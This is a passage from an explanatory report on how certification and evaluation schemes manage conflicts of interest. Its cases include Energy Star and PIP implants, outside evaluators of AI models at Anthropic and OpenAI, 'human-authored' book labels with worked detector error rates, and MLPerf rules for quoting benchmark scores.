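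TRUSTe mainly checked whether a site published a privacy policy and promised to follow it, so a site could qualify by disclosing bad practices in text that few people read. Dubious sites also had more to gain from a seal than well-known ones, so they had more reason to apply. A rival seal from the Better Business Bureau had stricter entry rules, and Edelman found that its holders were slightly safer than average. Edelman also noted that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and hadn't required any member to change its practices as a result.

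In 2014 the FTC acted against TRUSTe, which had told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each skipped check, and to stop misrepresenting its process. The settlement also required TRUSTe to report to the FTC on its children's privacy programme.

That didn't fix everything. In 2017 TRUSTe paid New York State $100,000 to settle a case about children's websites. Its scans for tracking software had sometimes left out most of the pages meant for children. Nobody seems to have repeated Edelman's comparison, so it isn't clear whether the seal became a better guide to a site's trustworthiness.

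### A gas-powered alarm clock

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested Energy Star over nine months by setting up four fake manufacturers and submitting 20 fictitious products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and didn't respond about the other three. The approved products included a gasoline-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator and an "air cleaner" whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Real companies contacted two of the fake manufacturers about buying their products because Energy Star had listed those manufacturers as partners.

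Applicants weren't paying for a favourable decision, but for most products the programme accepted the manufacturer's own figures, often without looking at them closely. The GAO's March 2010 report shows how easily a fraudulent application could succeed, but not how many real products had false labels. A few months earlier, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general had tested 60 labelled products and found that all but one met the standard.

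The agency began reviewing laboratory reports before it approved products. From 2011 manufacturers had to have their products tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by an outside body. Certifiers also had to retest at least a tenth of models each year, and roughly 95% of retested models passed in the years that followed. The agency publishes a list of products that lose the label. The new rules closed the gap that the GAO had used, but it's hard to tell whether they made genuine products more efficient, since nearly all of the inspector general's sample had passed under the old rules. The new rules also created a conflict of interest that Energy Star had avoided, because manufacturers now choose and pay their certifier.

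### Silicone that the inspectors never saw

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants for about 300,000 women worldwide. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants across Europe. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the industrial silicone and the records of buying it. The certifier never tested an implant or went through the company's purchase records, which would have listed far too little approved gel for the number of implants sold.

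The French medicines regulator found the silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. PIP's founder later went to prison. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to be alert and act on any sign that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed about what that meant for TÜV Rheinland. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held that the company had been negligent.

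The EU told certifiers in 2013 to make surprise visits and test samples. Its Medical Device Regulation, which applied from 2021, requires a surprise visit at least once every five years and generally stops a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. PIP's fraud lasted nearly a decade, so the required minimum might have meant only one or two surprise visits in that time, although even one could have been enough to expose it.

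National authorities also re-examined the certifiers, and many stopped certifying devices or lost the right to. Those that remained couldn't keep up with applications, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet the new rules. Nobody has shown how much fraud the changes have prevented.

### What each safeguard costs

If applicants can't choose their certifier, certifiers have no reward for being lenient. EU law applies the same principle to the accreditation of certifiers by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, so certifiers can't shop for an easier one. But a certifier assigned at random may lack the right expertise, and an applicant may not want to show its secrets to a certifier it didn't choose. The owner of a voluntary mark also has to persuade firms to accept random assignment when a competing mark would let them choose.

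Paying certifiers from a common fund stops an applicant from withholding the fee, but someone has to supply the money. In Gujarat the researchers raised it, so the experiment didn't test whether factories would keep paying for checks that could expose them. An industry that finances its own certifiers can also cut their budget. A flat fee gives certifiers a reason to do as little as possible, so their work needs repeat checks.

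Rotation alone looks weaker. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same factory applied throughout the experiment, yet auditors under the ordinary system still falsely reported 29% of readings as within the pollution limit. Each new auditor wanted future work, either from the same factory after a break or from another one. Rotation does help limit friendships between auditors and clients, and a newcomer may notice what a predecessor overlooked, but the newcomer also has to spend time learning how the client works.

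Repeat checks can expose a certifier's mistakes even when they cover a small share of its work. If a certifier wrongly passes ten products in a year, a random retest of 10% of certified products has a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, the chance is 89%. However, the scheme has to pay for a second competent laboratory, and that laboratory has to retest an online AI service before the model changes.

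A firm that fails with one certifier can quietly try another unless the first publishes its refusals. But publication may deter firms that are unsure of passing from applying, even if the process would have helped them improve. Others would withdraw just before the decision, so a scheme would have to publish late withdrawals as well. Certifiers might also worry about libel suits from the firms they name.

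Liability makes a certifier pay for some of the harm that its mistakes cause. It can work only if someone discovers the mistake and a court finds the certifier at fault. In TÜV Rheinland's case, this took more than a decade. Certifiers facing large claims will raise their fees, avoid risky products or leave the market, and a small certifier may go bankrupt before the victims get anything.

### Rules written by evaluators

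The outside evaluators who study the most capable AI models publish reports rather than award marks. They have a similar conflict of interest, because they need the AI company's permission to see anything that isn't public. Even unpaid evaluators have a reason to please the company if they want to be invited back.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of these evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that evaluates AI models, founded the forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules for evaluators, and they have their own reasons to avoid rules that would disqualify them. This risk of capture differs from the usual worry that AI companies will write the rules.

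AEF-1 bars the company being evaluated from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a checklist covers matters such as whether anyone on the team also works for the company or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects to the word "simultaneously" in the checklist question because an evaluator who left the company last month, or is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman reports that one member of a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess it, and that the checklist answer was still no. Readers could learn this from METR's own disclosures, but only because METR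 disclosed more than the question required.

The ban on control also applies only to the company under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking the rule. The evaluator would still have to disclose any equity the competitor held. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's new assessors, in April 2025. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, nothing in the public announcements shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

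Many people qualified to evaluate advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, so a four-year ban could leave too few evaluators. Requiring disclosure instead would exclude far fewer of them. American heart specialists take a middle course. A member of a guideline panel with a relevant tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, an AI evaluator who is discussing a job with the company could run tests but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

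### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 the two companies began letting outsiders work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, meaning they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has traditionally relied on donations rather than fees from AI companies. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reported. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

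One of the others is the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although the company thinks pooled or government money would be better, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

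On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Accenture doesn't appear to meet it. Its evaluators may be honest, but a harsh report could strain a much larger business relationship, and readers can't tell whether that risk affected the report's wording.

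METR's first big report under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say so, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

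A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to share the missing information, saying it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason may be a good one, but outsiders have to take METR's word for the evidence, whereas in Gujarat an engineering college could go back to the same chimney and measure again.

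OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail on the terms one assessor accepted. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings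 go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The restriction on internal models matters because a company's most capable model may be one it hasn't released. If Transluce found a serious problem in such a model, the board's committee would learn of it but the public would not. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

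OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge, but welcomes the pilot because the assessors are credible and nobody forced the company to admit them. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

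### Proposals that go further

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) had proposed stronger safeguards that January. Auditors would disclose all financial relationships, and companies would hire them on standard terms so that no company could shop for a favourable auditor. People who move between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Auditors would publish reports in a standard form, with redactions where necessary, and send the full version to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator.

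The paper also calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval and which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The paper calls for an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors, but doesn't settle on one. It also supports legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided that victims still have someone to sue. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in both the demand for audits and the legal protection.

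The table compares the four approaches.

| Choice | AEF-1 | Brundage and colleagues | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Leaves it to the company | The company, on standard terms | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff |
| Who pays | Bars financial control by the company | Alternatives to payment by the company, not yet chosen | Pays Accenture directly | Transluce takes no fee |
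| Rotation | None | Cooling-off periods, but no fixed rotation | None announced | Cooling-off periods, but no fixed rotation |
| Repeat checks | None | Outside reviews of audit quality | None announced | None announced |
| Bad findings | Evaluator discloses its working conditions | Standard public reports, with redactions | No veto over METR, but redactions | Redactions and delays; Transluce can't publish on internal models |
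| Liability | None | Conditional protection for auditors | None announced | None announced |

None of the four stops companies from choosing their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* comes closer to the Gujarat reform by proposing an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned evaluators to companies, it would need enough qualified teams to choose from, and so far a handful of organisations do most of this work. A company could be allowed to reject a team for a specific conflict of interest, but not for its past conclusions.

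Repeat checks could begin before such a body exists. Anthropic could let a second team, bound by the same confidentiality terms as METR, re-examine a random fifth of the findings that rest on redacted evidence. The second team could publish how often it agreed with those findings, without revealing the evidence. More people would know the company's secrets, and Anthropic would still have to agree to give the second team access.

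## A worked case: certifying that no AI was used

A certifier that vouches for a book as human-made can't rerun the writing of it, whereas a second team of evaluators can rerun a test on an AI model if the company gives them access. The certifier has to rely on the author's account, any drafts the author has kept, and the finished text.

Several organisations offer to certify that no AI was used. PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026) reported that BBC News had found at least eight initiatives with labels such as "No AI Was Used". Proudly Human (2026) calls its mark the only global one that verifies human-created work in multiple industries. A rival, VerifiedHuman, calls itself the global standard and compares its work to Fair Trade for coffee. By contrast, human-made.it gives its badges to anyone and offers a form for reporting cheats.

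### Four schemes

Not By AI is a badge mainly for websites. *Not By AI* (Willison, 2023) quotes the badge's 2023 wording, which allowed its use on text with "less than 10% of AI output". The people behind the badge told Website Planet that they ask free users for a pledge instead of vetting their work, because nobody can reliably tell AI-assisted work from fully human work.

Proudly Human runs more checks. According to BriefGlance's *Human-Certified* (2026), it confirms the applicant's identity, requires a pledge and a legally binding declaration, and runs the work through several AI detectors. It can also audit a work later, and it hears appeals from authors whose work a detector has wrongly flagged.

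Books By People, a British start-up, works through publishers. The Hustle's *In the AI age, human-made is the new organic* describes a questionnaire about the publisher's workflows and use of AI. In *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*, Books By People promises a short review of each title, covering the author's account of writing it, the manuscript's history and a "signature analysis" of the text. The company also tells publishers on its site that the UK Intellectual Property Office has approved its regulations. In July 2026 the Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/028* (2026) listed them as provisionally accepted, with approval to follow if nobody objected. Approval would cover the rules for using the mark and wouldn't show that the review can recognise AI text.

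The Authors Guild's mark relies on a signed licence. The Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* explains that an author promises that people wrote all but a trivial amount of the text, and that the Guild does not vet the book. The Guild does verify the author's identity, limit how many new titles one person can register in a year and list each title in a public database.

| | Not By AI | Proudly Human | Books By People | Human Authored (US) |
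|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text allowed | Under 10% (2023 wording) | A trivial amount | None that generates or rewrites "meaningful content" | A trivial amount |
| Evidence | Pledge from free users | Identity, pledge, declaration, detectors | Questionnaire, author's account, manuscript history, text analysis | Identity and signed licence |
| Price | Free, with paid plans | US$10 for a first book | Depends on turnover and number of titles | $10 per title, free for members |
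| Later checks | Free users' work goes unvetted | Audits | Annual spot checks planned | Staff monitoring and reports from readers |
| Risk for a cheat | A broken pledge | Liability under the declaration | The publisher no longer qualifies | Damages and removal from shops |

The Guild's penalties are the most severe on paper, but it expects that enforcing them could easily cost six figures. At $10 a title, it would need 10,000 paid registrations to raise $100,000. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* put participation at over 3,000 authors and 5,000 titles when the scheme opened to non-members in March 2026. Those titles had raised no fees, because only members could take part until then, and members pay nothing. Members' dues would have to cover most of the cost of a lawsuit.

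### Five uses of AI

The table applies each scheme's rules to five things a writer might do. "Probably" and "unclear" mark cases that the published definitions don't settle.

| Use of AI | Not By AI | Proudly Human | Books By People | Human Authored (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checking | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Machine translation of the whole text | Allowed | Probably not | Probably not | Not for the translated edition |
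| Research with a chatbot | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Allowed |
| AI-made cover | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The mark can't go on that cover |
| Editing that rewrites sentences | Allowed below 10% | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed beyond a trivial amount |

Suppose a novelist writes a book in Spanish and has a chatbot translate it into English. Not By AI explicitly allows translation, so the English edition could carry its badge. The Guild treats a translation as a separate work that needs its own certificate, and a chatbot would have produced nearly every word of this one. A reader who sees both marks in a shop has no way to know that their rules on translation differ.

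Certifiers also differ on AI editing. In an 80,000-word novel, the 10% rule would let AI write almost 8,000 words, or about 25 pages. A planned scheme called Authortegrity would have counted a book as human-authored if people had created at least half of it, according to Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*. The Guild sets no percentage, but accepts corrections to single words and not the rewriting of full sentences. This is easier for an author to apply than a percentage, though a few rewritten sentences in a long book might still be trivial.

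Buyers may assume that a label applies to a book's cover when it applies only to the text. One small publisher's label, "Human Authored, Edited, and Designed", includes the design, so a book with an AI-made cover would fail (Citizen Tribune, *Master Book Builders Introduces Its “Human Authored, Edited, and Designed” Label*). The Canadian label applies only to the text, even in picture books, as The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. A children's book with 500 words written by a person and 30 pictures made by an image generator could therefore qualify.

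AI outlining has caused the most trouble for Human Authored. In March 2026, the Authors Guild announced that using AI for researching, brainstorming or outlining would not disqualify a book. Authors complained that a detailed AI outline could replace much of the creative work. The Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* recounts that it then dropped "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the definition. The Guild now accepts AI outlining only at a very high level, and considers using AI to develop characters and plot contrary to the spirit of the mark.

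Its partners have kept the looser wording. The British Society of Authors permitted brainstorming when it launched its version, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. The Writers' Union of Canada launched a third version in November 2026, which is open to books made with AI research, brainstorming or outlining, according to the union's *Human Authored Program*. If a writer gets a chapter-by-chapter plot from a chatbot and then writes every sentence alone, the book seems to meet the Canadian definition but not the American one, although both versions use the name "Human Authored".

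Books By People has a similar ambiguity. Its definition, quoted in Rare Book Monthly, requires the structure and character development to come from the author and mentions AI only for spelling or formatting. But Geek Native reports that the scheme allows AI brainstorming, which can easily produce a structure.

Some of these disputes would matter less if a label showed how AI was used instead of giving a yes or no. The research group AlgoSoc summarized research on labels for AI-generated content and concluded that labels need to reflect degrees of AI involvement. A graded label would still depend on the writer's honesty and would take up more room on a book cover.

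### Proving an absence

AI leaves no substance in a text that a laboratory could test for, as it can test for gluten in bread. The Reuters Institute points out that the phrases people associate with AI are not exclusive to it, and that models learned them from human writing or from reviewers who preferred them. A writer can also use a phone to ask a chatbot for a scene, retype it in different words and delete the conversation.

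Signed declarations are the cheapest evidence. Canadian publishers told the Canadian Press in October 2026 that they had to rely on trust (BNN Bloomberg, *How Canadian publishers are pushing back against AI*, 2026). The Authors Guild objects to the term "honor system", because authors already make legally binding promises in every book contract, and publishers don't verify them before signing. This is a fair comparison, but a promise deters cheating only if the cheat might be caught. If a false mark would earn an author $500 and a court would award $20,000, cheating loses money on average once the chance of having to pay exceeds 2.5%. The chance may well be lower for a book that nobody examines.

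The Guild's identity check and limit on titles would hinder someone who uploads 200 AI-written books a year, but they would not stop an established novelist who had a chatbot write three chapters. The Guild told the publishing commentator Jane Friedman that Amazon, publishers and other companies that deal with scammers had advised it. In music, Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) similarly argues that such labels need an independent certifier because self-attestation is not enough.

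Drafts and edit histories are harder to fake. A document's history might show a chapter growing over four months, with dead ends and deleted scenes. But a patient cheat can retype AI text, and software can enter it slowly with invented corrections. Honest writers may have nothing to show because they write by hand or save over old files. A scheme that requires drafts should therefore tell authors so before they start the book.

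An interviewer can ask why a character disappeared from the second draft, or what the author cut. Someone who wrote the book can usually answer, though perhaps not about a novel from 2021. A cheat can prepare by studying the text, and interviews cost far more than a $10 fee. Interviews are probably most useful for settling doubts raised by other evidence.

Spot checks reduce the cost by examining only a few books. Suppose a publisher has certified 50 titles, three of them written by AI, and an inspector picks five at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the three is only 28%, and the inspector still has to recognise it. Spot checks are better at finding a publisher that ignores the rules altogether, because if half its titles are falsely certified, a sample of five is very likely to include one.

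### How accurate are detectors?

Early AI detectors were poor. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it that July. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English test for foreign learners. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written.

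All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays, or 20%. If their errors had been unrelated, they would all have agreed on about 3% at most. Schemes that use several detectors, such as Proudly Human, therefore can't count agreement between them as independent evidence.

Some commercial detectors have since become much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them and an open-source detector on nearly 2,000 human passages and AI-written counterparts. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium and long passages and could keep false accusations at or below 0.5%. Skilled readers can also do well. In a study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), the majority vote of five people who often use chatbots for writing was wrong on one of 300 articles.

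These results are encouraging for passages written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, but certifiers also have to judge mixtures. The models tested are now old, and a detector needs retesting whenever writers switch to new ones. Even a perfect detector couldn't tell whether a writer broke the Guild's rule against AI-developed plots, because sentences the writer wrote would look human even if the plot came from a chatbot.

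Winston AI, which sells AI detectors, relies heavily on its own detection technology to award websites its *HUMN-1 Certification badge*, a process it says takes a few minutes. If the detector misses AI text on a site, the badge is wrong too, and Winston AI has little commercial reason to look for such cases.

### What a flag means

Suppose a certifier receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 200. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 180 AI manuscripts and 40 human ones, so 40 of the 220 flags, or 18%, are wrong. It passes the other 780 manuscripts, including 20 that AI wrote.

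If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 manuscripts, the same detector catches 18 of them but also flags 49 of the 980 written by humans, so 73% of its flags are wrong.

| | 200 written by AI | 20 written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI manuscripts flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Human manuscripts flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 73% |
| Manuscripts passed | 780 | 933 |
| AI manuscripts among those passed | 20 (2.6%) | 2 (0.2%) |

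In both cases the detector is equally accurate and an honest author has a 5% chance of being flagged. But the second case has far fewer AI manuscripts to catch, so wrong flags make up most of the flags. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence against an author in a scheme that attracts few cheats. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of human work, wrong flags would fall to about 2% of all flags in the first case but only to about 21% in the second.

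A false accusation can hurt an author more than a missing logo would. In *100% Human*, Connell describes her relief when her publisher's screening software cleared her manuscript, since she had heard from other authors whose writing it had flagged. Degen, who worked on the Canadian programme, complains in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026) about people who feed other writers' work into detectors and publicly call those writers out.

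A certifier can use a flag as a reason to ask for drafts and an interview before deciding. Suppose that in the first case this second check clears 36 of the 40 flagged human authors, but also 36 of the 180 flagged AI manuscripts. The certifier then refuses 148 manuscripts, only four of them by humans. But it certifies 852, including 56 by AI, so the share of certificates that are false rises from 2.6% to 6.6%. A scheme has to decide how many false certificates it will accept to avoid refusing an honest writer, and it should publish both error rates. None of the four schemes appears to do so.

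### How fair trade groups adopted a common mark

Proudly Human compares itself to fair trade and organic certifiers, which also began with many labels. The first big fair trade label, Max Havelaar, appeared in the Netherlands in 1988 on coffee from small farmers in Mexico. Groups in other countries copied the idea under names such as TransFair and Fairtrade. A grower who exported to several countries could then face several sets of rules, and importers needed different packaging for each market.

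The national groups set up a common organisation in Bonn in 1997 to bring their standards and certification together. In 2002 it launched a shared mark, which most of them gradually adopted. Shoppers could recognise the same logo abroad, and companies could use the same packaging in several countries. The groups had agreed on common standards before they changed their logos, so the new mark had one meaning from the start.

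The American and Canadian groups kept a different logo, and in 2011 the American group announced that it would leave the international organisation, largely because it wanted to certify coffee from large estates as well as from small farmers' co-operatives. Many co-operatives and their supporters objected that estates would take their market. The international organisation set up a new American branch, so shoppers in the United States again had competing fair trade labels.

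### How organic food got a federal definition

American organic farmers had private certifiers from the 1970s, and some states passed their own laws. Their definitions varied, which made it hard to sell processed food with ingredients from several places. Parts of the industry asked for a national rule, and Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990.

The Department of Agriculture took until December 1997 to publish a draft. The draft left open the possibility of allowing genetically modified crops, irradiation and sewage sludge in organic production. The department received more than 275,000 comments, most of them critical, and dropped all three. It published the final rule in December 2000, and producers had to comply from October 2002, 12 years after the law passed.

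The rule gave "organic" one legal meaning across the country. Private certifiers stayed in business, but they now needed federal accreditation. Anyone who knowingly sold food falsely as organic risked a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. Some small farmers objected to the cost and paperwork. Certifiers with stricter rules could no longer require farms that used their logos to exceed the federal standard.

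Arthur Harvey, a blueberry farmer in Maine, sued because he thought the organic rule was too lax on synthetic substances in processed food. He won part of his case in 2005, but Congress changed the law that year to allow them again. So a public definition was still open to industry lobbying, and it didn't end fraud either. In 2019 a judge sentenced a Missouri farmer, Randy Constant, to prison for selling at least $142 million of grain under false organic claims.

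### Could either approach work for human-made books?

The three writers' organisations behind Human Authored most resemble the early fair trade groups. They serve different countries, already share a name and have little reason to compete for members. They could agree on a single rule for outlining with AI, much as the fair trade groups agreed on standards in 1997. But they would have to settle a disagreement between authors who see an AI outline as a research tool and those who see it as a ghostwriter.

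The commercial certifiers have less reason to join. Books By People markets its review as better than both detectors and "trust-based labels", so adopting a mark that relies on declarations would undermine its case to publishers. Proudly Human covers journalists and podcasts as well as books, so it would need a definition that works for all of them. If booksellers or a large online shop accepted only one mark, these companies might have to adopt it. No retailer has yet done for human-made books what importers and supermarkets did for fair trade coffee.

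A legal definition would require a government to decide how much AI help is too much. Government bodies have taken some early steps. The Guild's "trivial amount" follows guidance from the US Copyright Office on which parts of a work copyright can protect. In October 2026 Global News' *Library and Archives Canada cracking down on AI books amid copyright threats* reported that Canada's national library had limited the use of ISBNs, the numbers that identify books in the trade, for works created with AI. The Guild itself is lobbying instead for laws that would require labels on AI-generated content. Under such a law, human writers would not have to do anything, but publishers of AI books would have a reason to hide the AI use.

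Inspection is the biggest obstacle for either approach. According to the British government's *Organic food*, organic producers must keep thorough records of production and allow annual and random inspections. An inspector can look at a farm's fields and receipts, and check whether it has enough land to grow the grain it sold. Determined cheats can get past such checks, as Constant did, but a writer who uses a free chatbot may leave no records to inspect. Organic rules can also allow up to 5% non-organic ingredients because a factory can weigh them, but nobody can measure how much a chatbot contributed to a plot.

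Publishers disagree about whether to certify books as AI-free. *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026), a post by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, reports that Belgian publishers are considering a no-AI mark, while Austrian publishers have rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable. The Austrians adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use. A contract doesn't need one definition of AI use for every kind of book, because it can cover machine translation for a translator and plot outlines for a novelist, but readers don't see it.

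## Acting against false claims and misuse of a mark

A certified author who puts a scheme's "human-made" mark on a novel that a chatbot wrote has broken an agreement with the scheme owner. Someone who copies the logo onto such a novel without being certified has no such agreement but has infringed a trademark. A publisher that prints "written by a human" on such a book in plain type has done neither, although readers may be equally deceived. A scheme owner therefore has most power over those it has certified, less over outsiders who copy its mark, and hardly any over outsiders who make the same claim in words alone.

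### From complaint to sanction

Competitors and customers report some false claims, and a scheme owner can find others by buying marked products, searching online shops for its logo and comparing the sellers with its list of certificate holders. A scheme owner that only waits for complaints will miss anything customers can't notice.

Suppose Brightwell, the invented chatbot company, still has "certified AI chatbot" on its website, although its certificate covers only how it manages AI. Its certifier saves a copy of the page and sends Brightwell a notice that quotes the claim, cites the rule it breaks and sets a deadline for correcting it. Many cases probably end there, since a company can change a web page in minutes. Brightwell should also send a correction to any bank that received a brochure containing the claim.

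If Brightwell refuses, the certifier can suspend the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certificate is then temporarily invalid and Brightwell has to stop advertising it. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If Brightwell still hasn't fixed the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The certifier needs to publish a withdrawal, because a logo can stay on a website long after a company loses the right to use it.

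If a company keeps using the mark after that, the scheme owner can act against it much as it would against an outsider who copied the mark, and can also sue for breach of contract. Suing is easier if the contract sets what the company owes for each misuse. Reporting to a regulator is usually the last step, but a scheme owner that discovers a dangerous product or a deliberate fraud shouldn't work through every earlier step first.

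| Step | Certified firm that breaks the rules | Outsider that copies the mark | Outsider that uses only the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the misuse | Audits, retests and complaints | Searches of shops and websites | The same searches, but no right to inspect the product |
| Demand a correction | Under the contract | Under trademark law | By asking |
| Suspend or withdraw | Yes | Nothing to withdraw | Nothing to withdraw |
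| Tell the public | List the withdrawn certificate | Warn buyers about the fake | Criticise the claim |
| Go to court | For breach of contract and trademark infringement | For trademark infringement | Usually left to a competitor |
| Refer to a regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes, and often the only real threat |

The Open Source Initiative, which has no registered right to "open source", has had to rely on the last column against Meta.

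### Quoting an MLPerf score

MLCommons, an association of technology companies and researchers, has unusually detailed rules for claims about AI. Its MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast a computer system trains or runs AI models. Anyone can run the tests, so a chipmaker could tune a run until the result looked good and then advertise it beside a competitor's official score. MLCommons owns the MLPerf trademark and tries to prevent this by setting conditions for using the name.

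Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, only members and approved test partners can submit results for review. Anyone who quotes an unreviewed result must put "unverified" next to the score and add a note saying that MLCommons hasn't verified it. Dell Technologies' *Multinode Performance of Dell PowerEdge Servers with MLPerf Training v1.1* includes such a score. Dell's official time for training a speech-recognition model on one server was 105.6 minutes. After the submission deadline, Dell reran the test with different settings and got about 77 minutes, 27% less, which it could publish only as an unverified result.

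A firm must also name the submitter, the version of the test and the system. It may compare an MLPerf score only with a compatible MLPerf score, and must point out differences such as the number of chips. Firms that submitted results must wait until the official publication date to advertise them, and everyone else must wait another two weeks, so reviewed results are advertised first.

Under MLCommons rules, firms that submit results may publish comparisons of energy efficiency only if they use measured power, not a chip's power rating. MLCommons illustrates the difference with two invented companies that use the same chip at different power ratings. One system processes 1,000 frames a second with the chip rated at 250 watts, and the other processes 900 with the chip rated at 150 watts. Dividing speed by the chip's rating gives 4 and 6 frames per second per watt, so the slower system looks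 50% more efficient. But the complete systems drew 500 and 400 watts when measured, which gives 2 and 2.25 frames per second per watt, so the slower system is only 12.5% more efficient.

A firm can still choose its most flattering true result. When MLCommons published new scores in April 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top spots, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. The companies used different systems, models and scenarios, so their claims were only partly comparable.

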